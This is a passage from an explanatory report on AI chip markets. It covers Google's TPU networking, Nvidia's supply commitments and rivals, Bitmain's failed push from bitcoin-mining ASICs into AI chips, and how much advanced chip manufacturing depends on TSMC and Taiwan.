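A chatbot's answer requires many small exchanges between chips for every token, so delay matters more. For the TPU 8i, Google replaced the torus with a design called Boardfly. The four chips on each board all connect to one another, eight boards form a group, and 36 groups make up the 1,152-chip system. Vahdat says this shortens the longest path by more than half, which in the example would mean seven hops or fewer. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*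 (2026) reports that delay improves by up to 50%.

The network also has to keep working when parts fail. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a system of 9,600 would lose one about every four and a half hours. Google's largest systems automatically route data around faulty links, partly through optical switches that redirect beams of light with tiny mirrors. Google aims for the TPU 8t to do useful work more than 97% of the time.

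Nvidia sells the network along with the chips. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 linked GPUs and their accompanying CPUs. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data centre capacity has grown from about $18 billion with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to about $40 billion with Vera Rubin. A merchant rival therefore has to compete with the whole rack. Few start-ups can develop such a system alone, but a rich customer can buy much of the expertise. For Jalapeño, Broadcom handled the networking and Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, built the racks.

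### Booking scarce parts in advance

A finished design is worth little if the foundry and the memory makers have already promised their output to someone else. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers grew from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly because it ordered more memory. By October they had reached $390 billion, about thirteen times the cost of everything Nvidia sold in the October quarter. Nearly all the commitments in place in July were due by January 2029.

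Suppliers want firm commitments in return for capacity. S&P Global (2026) describes agreements worth at least $100 billion to the memory maker Micron, which its customers backed with $22 billion in financial commitments, including about $18 billion in cash deposits. Some of the agreements are take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer owes the money even if it no longer wants the memory. A start-up with an untested chip can hardly sign such a contract for billions of dollars, and without one it may be unable to get memory for its processor.

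Large challengers can borrow against their future demand. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's expansion includes about $35 billion of debt to buy more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems. Broadcom has agreed, under certain conditions, to support much of the financing if Anthropic stops paying.

Nvidia also helps its customers secure buildings and power. In August 2026 it guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations at the Ohio campus, where OpenAI will lease space for 20 years. The guarantee gives OpenAI better access to credit. But the 4.25-gigawatt site will house only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions, which keeps out other chip designers.

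### Is Nvidia's lead eroding?

The strongest challenge comes from Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's TPUs had a combined capacity of almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (range 3.1 million to 4.5 million). In April 2026 Google announced that it would also sell TPUs to some customers for their own data centres, and it delivered the first ones in the second quarter.

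Outside demand for Google's TPUs is growing. Google had nearly 100 TPU customers by November, according to Yicai. Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that Meta is among the companies that have installed the chips. Oracle (2026) announced in October that it would offer TPUs through its own cloud from 2027. OpenAI reportedly plans to buy some, though neither OpenAI nor Google has confirmed it. Kitson (2026), in *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition*, describes two more TPU models for 2027.

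Anthropic is the largest known customer for TPUs. Parekh adds up the figures in Anthropic's stock market filing and finds roughly $400 billion of TPU-related spending, about half of the company's planned computing costs. That includes $161.2 billion for leases of TPU systems and $114.5 billion for Google's cloud, an undisclosed share of which is for TPUs. The remaining $125 billion to $150 billion is Anthropic's estimate of what it might spend between 2028 and 2031. The leases alone are a very large order for a chip that competes with Nvidia's.

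Anthropic is also a big outside user of Amazon's Trainium chips. Its agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity, according to inter.capital, an investment site. Much of the outside demand for both companies' chips so far therefore comes from a single AI developer.

Nvidia's data centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia now expects revenue to grow by about 75% in the fiscal year to January 2028, up from the 70% it forecast in August.

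Even Nvidia's rivals in chip design keep buying its chips. Google was one of the first customers for Vera Rubin, and INDmoney, another investment site, reports that Amazon will deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. According to Parekh, OpenAI has committed to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

Nvidia also has many customers who could never justify designing their own chip. Its CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond the hyperscalers, and Estrada (2026) presents this share as an answer to doubts about demand. In the October quarter, revenue from smaller clouds, industry and other businesses rose 195% to $47.5 billion, while hyperscale revenue rose by about 71%. But Nvidia acknowledges that hyperscalers rent capacity from the smaller clouds, so some of this revenue still depends on hyperscaler demand.

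Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia's own money. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia has announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, in addition to its guarantees. The purchases are real, but they are weaker evidence that customers prefer Nvidia's chips than purchases made without its help would be.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the following fiscal year, which suggests that the fall is more likely a result of expensive components than an early effect of competition.

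Both companies' sales figures are hard to interpret because accelerators are scarce. A buyer who can't get enough GPUs will take TPUs as well, and Nvidia can double its revenue while other designers grow just as fast. Measured by computing capacity, Google seems to have grown about as fast as the market.

Nvidia's lead therefore held through the autumn of 2026, and the best evidence that it will shrink comes from orders for 2027 and later. Nvidia is most vulnerable in inference for the largest AI developers, who can afford to tune their software for several chips. Smaller customers have fewer reasons to leave, unless cloud companies offer them TPUs or Trainium chips that run their existing code at a clearly lower price.

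## Why did a bitcoin-mining company make AI chips, and how far did it get?

Bitmain, a four-year-old company in Beijing, tried to enter Nvidia's market in 2017. It was rich because most of the world's bitcoin mining ran on its machines. Its founders thought that AI, like mining, required a huge amount of simple arithmetic that a specialised chip could do more cheaply than a GPU. They were right about the arithmetic, but an AI chip also needs fast memory, software and customers with programs to run on it, and Bitmain had learned little about those from mining.

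### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with a public ledger of transactions, the blockchain. Roughly every ten minutes, one of many competing computers, called miners, adds a block of new transactions to the ledger and receives new bitcoins as a reward. IEEE Spectrum's *Why the Biggest Bitcoin Mines Are in China* likens the competition to a raffle. A miner takes a short summary of the block (the header), inserts an arbitrary number (the nonce) and puts the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a number nobody can predict. If the number is low enough, the miner wins; otherwise it changes the nonce and tries again.

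Xie, Davidson and colleagues, in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*, give the winning condition as

SHA256(SHA256(header)) < 65,535 × 2²⁰⁸ / D

where SHA256 is bitcoin's hash function, which the miner applies twice, and D is the difficulty. A hash can be any number below 2²⁵⁶, so a miner needs about 4.3 billion × D attempts on average. The network adjusts D about every two weeks to keep the interval between blocks near ten minutes. No attempt depends on another, so a chip can test as many nonces at once as it has circuits for.

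A miner's income depends on its share of all the hashes miners compute. If every miner doubles its speed, the difficulty doubles and nobody earns more, so the profit goes to whoever uses the least electricity per hash. Bitmain's Antminer S9 computed 14 trillion hashes a second and drew about 1,400 watts. In July 2017, at a mine in Ordos, Inner Mongolia, where power cost 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, one S9 used about $1.34 of electricity a day and earned about $10. A machine that needed ten times as much power for the same hashes would have lost money.

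This pressure pushed miners from ordinary processors to GPUs in 2010, and from 2013 to ASICs that can do nothing else.

### How Bitmain won the mining market

Jihan Wu and Micree Zhan founded Bitmain in 2013. Wu was an investment analyst who had put his savings into bitcoin, and Zhan was a chip designer with a struggling start-up. Quartz reported in August 2017 that Zhan took six months to get from an idea to a finished mining chip. The first Antminer went on sale in November 2013.

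Slower rivals suffered, including Butterfly Labs, a company in Kansas. Xie and colleagues describe how it took orders in June 2012 for machines it planned to ship in November. Its chip drew four to eight times as much power as expected, so engineers had to redesign every machine, and customers waited until almost November 2013 for the last machines.

Bitmain nearly failed as well. The bitcoin price crashed in 2014, and few people wanted to buy mining machines. Several rivals went out of business, but Bitmain survived and released the Antminer S5, which used about a third less power than the first model. When the price recovered, miners chose the S5, and Zhan told Quartz that Bitmain made a 50% profit margin on it. IEEE Spectrum attributes the company's lead to supplying a better product in large quantities, which no competitor had managed to do.

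Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances* reports that Bitmain had 74.5% of the market for mining machines by sales revenue by 2017, according to research for its stock market prospectus. That share alone adds 5,550 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, so that market was more concentrated than the market for AI accelerators in late 2025, which scored about 4,820 by computing capacity. Wu thought this was normal, and told IEEE Spectrum that any specific area of the ASIC business has room for only one or two players. Bitmain's revenue rose from $278 million in 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2017, according to CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain Just Officially Filed for an IPO* (2018).

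### Why AI?

Bitmain started work on AI at the end of 2015, a year after the bitcoin crash almost ruined it. Wu said in 2017 that the company could not rely solely on bitcoin.

Wu later gave a political reason too. The Chinese government cracked down on cryptocurrency trading in 2017 and hinted in 2018 that it might restrict mining. But it supported AI, and had announced in July 2017 that it wanted China to lead the field by 2030. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *The World’s Dominant Crypto-Mining Company Wants to Own AI* (2018), Wu said a Chinese company had to be prepared, and he estimated that AI chips could bring in up to 40% of Bitmain's revenue within five years. The crackdown can't have been the original motive, because the AI work was already well under way, but it probably made the plan more urgent.

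Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights and Strategy, suggested further motives to TechNode (2018), a news site on Chinese technology. Bitmain might benefit from the excitement around AI and from Chinese buyers' preference for Chinese chips. It might also get better prices from TSMC by ordering more wafers.

### What mining had taught Bitmain

Bitmain had advantages over an ordinary start-up. It could pay for the work out of its mining profits, and it designed chips quickly. Its first AI chip went to the foundry in April 2017, about a year and a half after the project began. It also had a strong position at TSMC. Bernstein Research estimated in early 2018 that Bitmain was probably among the five biggest customers for the foundry's most advanced process.

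Bitmain's engineers were used to designing for low power. Timo Hanke, a former chief technology officer of another mining-machine maker, told IEEE Spectrum that power matters more than speed in a mining chip. Each of Bitmain's S9 mining machines holds 189 chips, and a controller adjusts the fans, voltage and clock speed to suit the air temperature.

Bitmain also knew how to run large buildings cheaply. Its Ordos mine housed about 21,000 machines in warehouses, used cheap electricity, and had a simple cooling system that ran water over metal strips in the window openings. Quartz reported that Bitmain might later build data centres full of AI machines and rent them out, as it already did with mining machines. Its mining experience was probably less useful for this than it sounds, because a mining machine just receives a block header and sends back a number, and the other machines carry on if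 it breaks down. In a large AI system, one slow or broken chip can hold up many others.

### Where the two kinds of chip differ

Xie and colleagues compare data centres full of bitcoin chips with data centres full of AI chips. For both bitcoin mining and AI, they estimate the total cost of buying and running the hardware, per unit of work, for a GPU and for a 28 nm ASIC.

| | Bitcoin mining | Neural networks |
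|---|---|---|
| GPU in the comparison | AMD 7970 | Nvidia K20X |
| Cost of the GPU relative to the ASIC, for the same work | 1,057 times | 199 times |
| Memory on the ASIC | Little or none | Large |
| Links between ASICs | None | Fast links |

The 199-fold cost reduction is a poor guide to what Bitmain could expect from an ASIC, because it compares a design that the researchers modelled with an old GPU that had no matrix units. The advantage is much smaller between products that people could use. Google's first TPU did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a server with Nvidia's K80, an older GPU. Training an image classifier on the second-generation TPU cost a little over half as much as on Nvidia's V100, the company's best data centre GPU in 2017. That saving came partly from the software, since the TPU version went through the training images 64 times and the GPU version 84 times. It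 also depended on what Google and Amazon chose to charge for renting the chips.

Nvidia narrowed the gap by building matrix units into its GPUs. Because GPU makers can add such circuits, AI is a harder market for an ASIC designer than bitcoin mining, where they never added circuits for the hash function. In AI, Bitmain had to stay ahead of a competitor that could copy its chip's main advantage and already had the customers.

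The other differences are in memory, links and software. Because a block header is tiny, a mining chip needs almost no memory. It also exchanges no data with neighbouring chips, whereas an AI chip depends on both memory and links. A designer can license some of the circuits, including those that connect a 28 nm chip to outside memory and to a host computer. At the late-2016 prices that Xie and colleagues list, these cost about $1.15 million in total, which Bitmain could easily afford. But they only move data in and out of the chip, and the designer still has to keep the arithmetic units supplied with data.

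Software was a bigger obstacle. Every mining chip runs the same function, so its owner only has to plug it in. AI customers run many kinds of neural networks and expect a compiler, a program that turns each network into instructions for the chip. Feldman (2017) suggested in *Machine Learning Pulls Processor Architectures onto New Path* that Nvidia's software might matter more to its success than the speed of its chips.

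Xie and colleagues also offer a rule for when an ASIC is worth designing. The computing it would replace should cost at least twice as much per year as the design, and the ASIC should at least halve that cost. For example, a $10 million design that halves a $20 million annual computing bill pays for itself in a year. In mining, Bitmain could meet this rule on its own, because it could run its own chips and sell the bitcoins. In AI, it had little computing of its own to do, so it had to persuade other companies to buy the chip, whereas Google could use TPUs for its own services.

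### The BM1680

Bitmain announced its first AI chip, the BM1680, on 25 October 2017 and launched it at a conference in Beijing on 8 November. The brand name, Sophon, comes from a tiny supercomputer in the Chinese science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

TSMC made the BM1680 on a 28 nm process, although the S9's chips already used 16 nm. The older process was a defensible choice for a product with uncertain sales. Xie and colleagues put the cost of a set of masks at $2.25 million for 28 nm and $5.7 million for 16 nm, and argue that using the newest process for a new kind of accelerator can be a mistake.

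WikiChip Fuse's *Bitcoin giant Bitmain enters the AI market with the BM1680 neural processor* (2017) describes a chip with 64 cores and 32 megabytes of memory on the die. Its peak speed was 2 trillion 32-bit operations a second. IEEE Spectrum's *Bitcoin’s Biggest Tech Player to Release AI Chips and Computers* reports that it typically used 25 watts, and 41 watts at full load. Bitmain said the design was systolic, like Google's TPU.

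The chip came on a card called the SC1, which cost $589 according to DV Hardware. A larger card held two chips, and a server held four. The server included software for detecting faces and analysing video.

Bitmain (2017) promoted the BM1680 for training as well as inference and claimed full compatibility with popular AI platforms. Its list of platforms includes the frameworks Caffe and Darknet, but most of the other entries are individual neural networks, such as ResNet. The list omits PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, so developers who used either had no assurance that their existing programs would run.

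Bitmain hoped to sell to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, China's largest internet companies. Janet Zhao, who worked on the chip, told IEEE Spectrum that these companies were worried about the cost, power consumption and supply of GPUs and were looking for a new vendor. By March 2018 Bitmain had about 100 customers, mostly internet companies and firms in public security, but it didn't name them. Baidu and the city government of Fuzhou became clients, according to Caixin's *Cryptomining Giant’s Choice of New AI Head Signals Strategy Shift* (2020), which doesn't mention Alibaba or Tencent.

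### Was it more efficient than Nvidia's V100?

The table compares peak speeds and maximum power. The V100 figures come from its July 2017 data sheet (NVIDIA, 2017), and the values per watt are calculated from the other columns. The V100's matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products at higher precision.

| Hardware | Power, watts | 32-bit, trillion operations per second | 32-bit, billion per second per watt | Tensor cores, trillion operations per second | Tensor cores, billion per second per watt |
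|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM1680, chip alone | 41 | 2 | 49 | none | |
| SC1 card, one BM1680 | 85 | 2 | 24 | none | |
| Two-chip card | 150 | 4 | 27 | none | |
| V100, standard card | 250 | 14 | 56 | 112 | 448 |
| V100, server module | 300 | 15 | 50 | 120 | 400 |

The V100's wattage includes its memory, so the SC1 card is a fairer comparison than the BM1680 chip alone. The standard V100 does about 2.4 times as many 32-bit operations per watt as the SC1, and about 19 times as many operations per watt with its tensor cores. If only the chip's own power is counted, the BM1680 almost matches the V100 in 32-bit operations per watt. Some writers quote slightly higher speeds for the V100's server module, 15.7 trillion and 125 trillion operations per second. These come from a later data sheet by NVIDIA (2019) and make little difference to the comparison.

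Neural networks rarely need full 32-bit precision, so the larger gap is more accurate for most AI work, although real programs don't reach peak speed on either chip.

The old manufacturing process explains only part of the gap. Google's first TPU was also a 28 nm chip, but it drew about 40 watts and did up to 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, 46 times the BM1680's rate. It reached that rate because it handled only inference, for which 8 bits are enough. Bitmain devoted chip area and power to 32-bit arithmetic so that its chip could also train networks.

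Yet the BM1680 was poorly equipped for training. Its memory delivered 85 gigabytes a second, against 900 for Nvidia's V100. Bitmain's link between chips carried 50 gigabytes a second, and its cards joined two chips at most, whereas Nvidia could connect up to eight V100s at 300 gigabytes a second. WikiChip's *Sophon BM1680* notes that longer chains of chips were possible in theory but that power, heat and the connection to the host computer limited them.

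Price was the BM1680's best feature. Seven of its SC1 cards cost $4,123 and matched a V100's 32-bit speed on paper. But matching the V100's tensor cores would have taken 56 cards, costing about $33,000 and drawing 4,760 watts. These figures don't support Bloomberg Businessweek's statement that the chip was more powerful than high-end graphics cards for some kinds of deep learning.

### From the data centre to the camera

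Bitmain's next chip, the BM1682, followed in March 2018. According to WikiChip's *Sophon*, it raised the speed to 3 trillion 32-bit operations a second on the same 28 nm process. Peddie's overview of the chip family, *Bitmain’s AI chips are real—and radioactive*, at one point calls this chip the "BM1882".

The BM1880, from October 2018, was an edge chip, designed to run neural networks inside a camera or other device instead of in a data centre. It used 2.5 watts and did 1 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or the equivalent of 2 trillion with a shortcut that saves multiplications in image processing. Linaro (2018), an organisation that develops software for Arm processors, announced a $129 board for developers who wanted to try the chip. Peddie reports that few commercial products used it.

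Bitmain still planned to make a chip for training. WikiChip's *Sophon BM1684*, which gives preliminary data, describes a 12 nm chip for training and inference, due in late 2018, that would do 6 trillion 32-bit operations a second. The roadmap also included a faster BM1686 for June 2019. The BM1684 that Bitmain eventually sold was designed for video. Peddie lists it at 17.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with circuits that can decode 32 high-definition video streams at once. Peddie's account of the chip family does not mention the BM1686.

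| Chip | Process | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM1680 | 28 nm | 2 (32-bit) | Training and inference |
| BM1682 | 28 nm | 3 (32-bit) | Servers |
| BM1880 | 28 nm | 1 to 2 (8-bit) | Edge devices |
| BM1684 | 12 nm | 17.6 (8-bit) | Video analysis |
| BM1684X | 12 nm | 32 (8-bit) | Edge devices |
| BM1688 | Not given | 16 (8-bit), 0.5 (32-bit) | Edge devices |

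By the time of the BM1688, the aim had shifted from training models to running them in devices such as cameras, so the chip has only a quarter of the BM1680's 32-bit speed. These chips are also slow by data centre standards. A BM1684X has about 1.6% of an H100's 8-bit speed, so it would take more than 60 of them to match one H100.

The move made commercial sense. A camera runs a small network on one chip, so it needs neither expensive memory nor fast links. A camera maker may use only a few AI models for years, which makes the cost of adapting software easier to bear. Many of Bitmain's early customers were in public security, where there was demand for face recognition.

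The chips reached that market. Two hardware makers, Radxa and Firefly, sell small computers with the BM1684X, and the newer chips support PyTorch and TensorFlow. Peddie argues that the design of a mining chip applies directly to edge AI, citing parallel arithmetic, low power and custom memory. The first two points are convincing, but mining chips have hardly any memory, so Bitmain must have learned memory design elsewhere.

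### Retreat

Mining paid for Bitmain's AI work, and the AI chips earned very little. Bitcoin News' *Bitmain Files for IPO* breaks down the company's revenue for the first half of 2018, based on the prospectus. Mining hardware brought in $2,684 million, Bitmain's own mining $94 million, its mining pools $43 million and services to mining farms $22 million. Total revenue was $2,846 million, leaving about $3 million, or 0.1%, for everything else. If that remainder included AI chips, their sales over the six months were worth at most about 5,000 SC1 cards. The chips had been on sale for less than a year, so low sales were to be expected, but their share of revenue was far below 40%.

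The mining business was already weakening. According to CoinDesk, Bitmain's gross margin fell from 55% in 2016 to 48% in 2017 and 36% in the first half of 2018. Even so, Reuters' *Cryptocurrency giant Bitmain chooses Hong Kong for IPO* (2018) reports a profit of $742 million for those six months. Then the market for mining machines collapsed. Bitcoin fell from a peak of about $20,000 in December 2017 to just over $3,000 a year later.

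Bitmain applied in September 2018 to list its shares in Hong Kong, where it reportedly hoped to raise up to $3 billion. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that falling coin prices threatened both Bitmain's own mining and the demand for its chips. The application expired in March 2019, according to The Star's *Crypto mining giant Bitmain lets Hong Kong IPO application lapse* (2019). Without the listing, Bitmain had less money to spend on its AI chip business, which was still losing money.

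Bitmain was still investing in new chips, but it used the newest process for its mining chips, which had proven sales. In September 2018 it announced a 7 nm mining chip (Bitmain, *BM1391 Chip Uses the 7nm Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, 2018), while its AI chips were still on 28 nm.

The founders disagreed. Zhan wanted to expand the AI business, and Wu wanted to protect mining. In December 2018 Wu pushed for large layoffs and Zhan resisted, according to a partial transcript of a staff meeting published in CoinDesk's *Leaked Transcript Details Power Struggle Inside Bitcoin Mining Giant Bitmain* (2019). Both then agreed to step down as co-chief executives. In October 2019 Wu returned and removed Zhan from all his posts, although Zhan owned 36% of the holding company and Wu only about 20%. Wu told staff that AI was a "venture investment" that mining had to fund.

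Accounts differ on how much AI had to do with the founders' split. TechNode's *Bitmain’s Wu Jihan ousts co-founder in dramatic comeback* (2019) ties their falling-out to the AI chips. In Caixin's *Boardroom Battle at Crypto Giant Leads to Ouster of Co-Founder Zhan* (2019), people close to the company pointed more broadly to old disputes over growth and how to cope with the volatile cryptocurrency market. The transcript contains only Wu's side.

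In January 2020 more than 300 of Bitmain's 1,500 employees worked on AI, and the company planned to lay off about half of them. Wang Jun, the new head of the AI business, told Caixin that it would "scale back" and concentrate on products it could sell in large numbers. Bitmain said it had to save money because the number of new bitcoins per block would halve in May. A former employee cited in *Bitmain's Ousted Chairman Says Firm's Job Losses Are Like 'Committing Suicide'* (Lv, 2020) disputed this, saying that Bitmain could easily afford its $70 million annual payroll and that Wu mainly wanted to get rid of opponents.

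Both explanations may be partly true. If AI staff earned the company average, they cost about $14 million a year, a small sum for a company that had made $742 million in six months. But the AI business had little revenue to justify keeping it once its main supporter had gone.

Zhan won back control, and Wu left in January 2021 to run Bitdeer, a mining company that split off from Bitmain. The Sophon chips continued under Sophgo, a separate company that Zhan founded in 2019, according to Peddie. Bitmain remains a privately owned maker of mining machines.

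### What people expected in 2017 and 2018

Bitmain's managers and outside observers made several forecasts that can now be checked. Most of them appeared in Quartz, Bloomberg Businessweek and TechNode.

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wang Jun: AI will move from GPUs to ASICs, as mining did | Partly right |
| Michael Taylor, University of Washington: a mining company could compete with Google and Nvidia | Wrong for data centres |
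| Jihan Wu: AI chips could bring in up to 40% of revenue within five years | Almost certainly wrong |
| Allen Tang, Bitmain: Sophon will focus on video analysis | Right |
| Karl Freund, Moor Insights: a fast chip is much easier to build than a global business | Right |
| Karl Freund: ASICs may not keep up with changes in AI | Mostly wrong |
| Michael Feldman: GPUs with matrix units and separate AI chips may both find markets | Right |

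Wang expected ASICs to replace GPUs completely in AI, as they had in mining. ASICs became important, but Nvidia's GPUs still made up about two-thirds of the capacity that the five largest designers shipped in late 2025. The companies that succeeded with ASICs were mostly cloud companies with huge workloads of their own.

Taylor, one of Xie's co-authors, reasoned that the winners in mining had survived brutal competition and knew how to keep data centre costs down. He correctly predicted that many kinds of ASIC data centre would appear, but he was wrong to expect that skill at controlling hardware costs would be enough.

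Wu's five years ended in 2023. Outsiders can't check the exact share because Bitmain doesn't publish regular accounts, but by then the AI chips belonged to Sophgo and Bitmain still depended on mining for its income.

Freund argued that designers fix the logic of an ASIC early and can't react when the field changes. Such a change began in June 2017, two months after the BM1680 design went to the foundry, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, which later took over language processing. But transformers also consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and Google adapted its TPUs to them over several generations. The risk Freund described is greatest for a company that can't afford to develop the next generation of its chip.

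Sag's prediction that Bitmain would get preferential treatment in China is harder to judge. The city government of Fuzhou became a client, but not necessarily because the chips were Chinese. None of these forecasters mentioned the risk of losing access to TSMC, which eventually did the most damage to the Sophon line. The United States put Sophgo on its Entity List in January 2025.

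## Who can manufacture advanced chips, and how far does this depend on Taiwan?

Losing access to TSMC is damaging for a chip designer because few other companies can do the same work. Only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States offer outside customers manufacturing processes close to TSMC's newest, and neither makes many data centre accelerators. China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes fairly advanced chips without EUV machines, mostly for Chinese customers.

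Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The AI industry therefore depends on Taiwan as well as on TSMC. The company's new factories in Arizona reduce the industry's dependence on Taiwan, but not on TSMC.

### Why only three companies are left

More than twenty companies made leading-edge chips around 2001. Most eventually stopped investing in newer manufacturing processes, and GlobalFoundries, one of the last remaining, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018.

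The cost of a factory, or fab, is the most obvious reason. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of building and equipping a 2 nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion. Suppose the owner of a $30 billion fab writes off the cost over five years and can process 40,000 wafers a month. The write-off is $6 billion a year, or $12,500 per wafer at full capacity and $25,000 at half capacity. A newcomer needs large orders to lower its cost per wafer, but customers want to see a working process before they place them.

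TSMC can pay for new fabs out of its profits. Yicai reports revenue of $46.7 billion and an operating margin of 58.7% for the third quarter of 2026. That gives an operating profit of about $27 billion, roughly the cost of one 2 nm fab.

Volume also improves the process itself, because every wafer shows the engineers where defects arise. Suppose a new process starts with 0.4 fatal defects per square centimetre and improves to 0.1. By the Poisson formula for yield, the results for a small phone chip and a large accelerator die are very different:

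| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die | Flawless 8 cm² dies out of 72 on a wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 4% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% | 32 |

A phone maker can accept the figures in the first row, but a designer of large accelerators usually can't, even after salvaging some faulty dies. Phone companies, above all Apple, have long been early customers for TSMC's new processes, and their orders pay for much of the learning that later makes large dies affordable. A rival without such orders has to learn more slowly or pay for the learning itself.

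Customers also have to trust a foundry with their designs, often years before the product goes on sale. TSMC sells no chips of its own, whereas Samsung and Intel compete with some of the companies they want as customers. Moving a design to another foundry is expensive because engineers lay out a chip for one foundry's process and have to redo much of that work for another. Tesla is paying for such rework on its AI5 chip for self-driving systems. Samsung completed its version of the design in July, according to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*.

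All three foundries depend on the Dutch company ASML for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Because glass absorbs EUV light, the machines direct it with mirrors, which the German firm Zeiss makes. ASML can't increase production quickly because it depends on specialist suppliers like Zeiss. TSMC said in October that chipmaking equipment was still in short supply (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*).

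ASML's monopoly limits how many advanced fabs the world can build, but it doesn't explain TSMC's lead, because Samsung and Intel can buy the same machines. Intel received the first of ASML's newer "High-NA" machines, which print finer lines, in December 2023, while TSMC plans to adopt them only in 2030. In a transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, denies that the delay is a disadvantage and says the technology will be mature by then. Intel's 14A process, which is designed to use High-NA, will test his claim. Intel plans volume production for 2028, according to Shilov's *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* (2026).

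Even a very rich newcomer may need TSMC's help. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing a partnership with them. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory.

### Samsung and Intel in late 2026

| Foundry | Newest process in volume production | Next step | AI chips for outside customers |
|---|---|---|---|
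| TSMC | 2 nm, since late 2025 | A14 (1.4 nm), 2028 | Almost all leading accelerators |
| Samsung | 2 nm, in South Korea | 2 nm in Texas, 2027 | Tesla's car chips, a few accelerators |
| Intel | 18A, mostly for its own processors | 14A, 2028 | No confirmed accelerator; packaging for Microsoft |

Tesla is Samsung's biggest foundry customer for AI chips and has a $16.5 billion agreement with it for the AI6 chip. Samsung will make Tesla's chips at a new fab in Taylor, Texas. Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) says that mass production there should start in 2027. These chips do the same kind of arithmetic as data centre accelerators, but Tesla designs them mainly for its own products, so they are of little use to a company that wants to train a large model. Samsung also agreed in 2023 to make an inference chip for Groq on a 4 nm process.

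Samsung may get larger orders because TSMC's 2 nm capacity is short. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer, according to Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*. Broadcom is another possible customer, and its order would be especially valuable because Broadcom helps many other companies get their accelerators made. But Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, argues that Samsung first has to show competitive yields and stable output at Taylor.

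Intel is further behind as a foundry. In November 2026 it signed its first outside customer for 18A-P, an improved version of its 18A process. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) calls this a milestone Intel had chased for years. Intel named neither the customer nor the product. The process has been in risk production since June, with Intel making small batches to prove it works. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and that Intel hasn't explained how the new deal differs. The contract is therefore weak evidence of large-scale demand.

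Intel's foundry business lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter, although the company has cut the cost of 18A production by 40% (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Some customers are considering buying shares in Intel or paying in advance to secure capacity (Shilov, 2026, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*). This suggests that they want a second supplier badly enough to help fund it, but they may not go ahead.

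Intel's packaging may matter more to AI for now than its chip fabrication. Its EMIB technology joins dies through small silicon bridges set into the base, so it doesn't need a large interposer. Microsoft is the first company to disclose that it will use EMIB for its own chips, according to *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?* (박, 2026). That deal is separate from the 18A-P contract. Intel itself has relied on TSMC for AI chips, including its 2024 Gaudi 3 accelerator.

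### Wafers, packaging and memory

A finished accelerator needs processor dies, a place on a packaging line and stacks of HBM. Extra supply of one doesn't help while another is short. Suppose each accelerator uses two processor dies and eight memory stacks. The number that the industry can finish in a month is then

N = min(G/2, P, S/8)

where G is the number of good processor dies, P the number of accelerators the packaging lines can assemble, and S the number of memory stacks. The following figures are invented. The foundry processes 10,000 wafers with 40 good dies each, so G is 400,000. The packaging lines can assemble 150,000 accelerators, and the memory makers deliver 1,280,000 stacks.

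| Case | Dies allow | Packaging allows | Memory allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200,000 | 150,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| 50% more wafers | 300,000 | 150,000 | 160,000 | 150,000 |
| 20% more packaging | 200,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 20% more packaging, 25% more memory | 200,000 | 180,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 |

In the second row, the foundry has made 5,000 extra wafers of dies that nobody can use yet. In the third, a 20% increase in packaging raises output by less than 7% because memory becomes the limit. A government that pays only for a new wafer fab may therefore get no additional accelerators.

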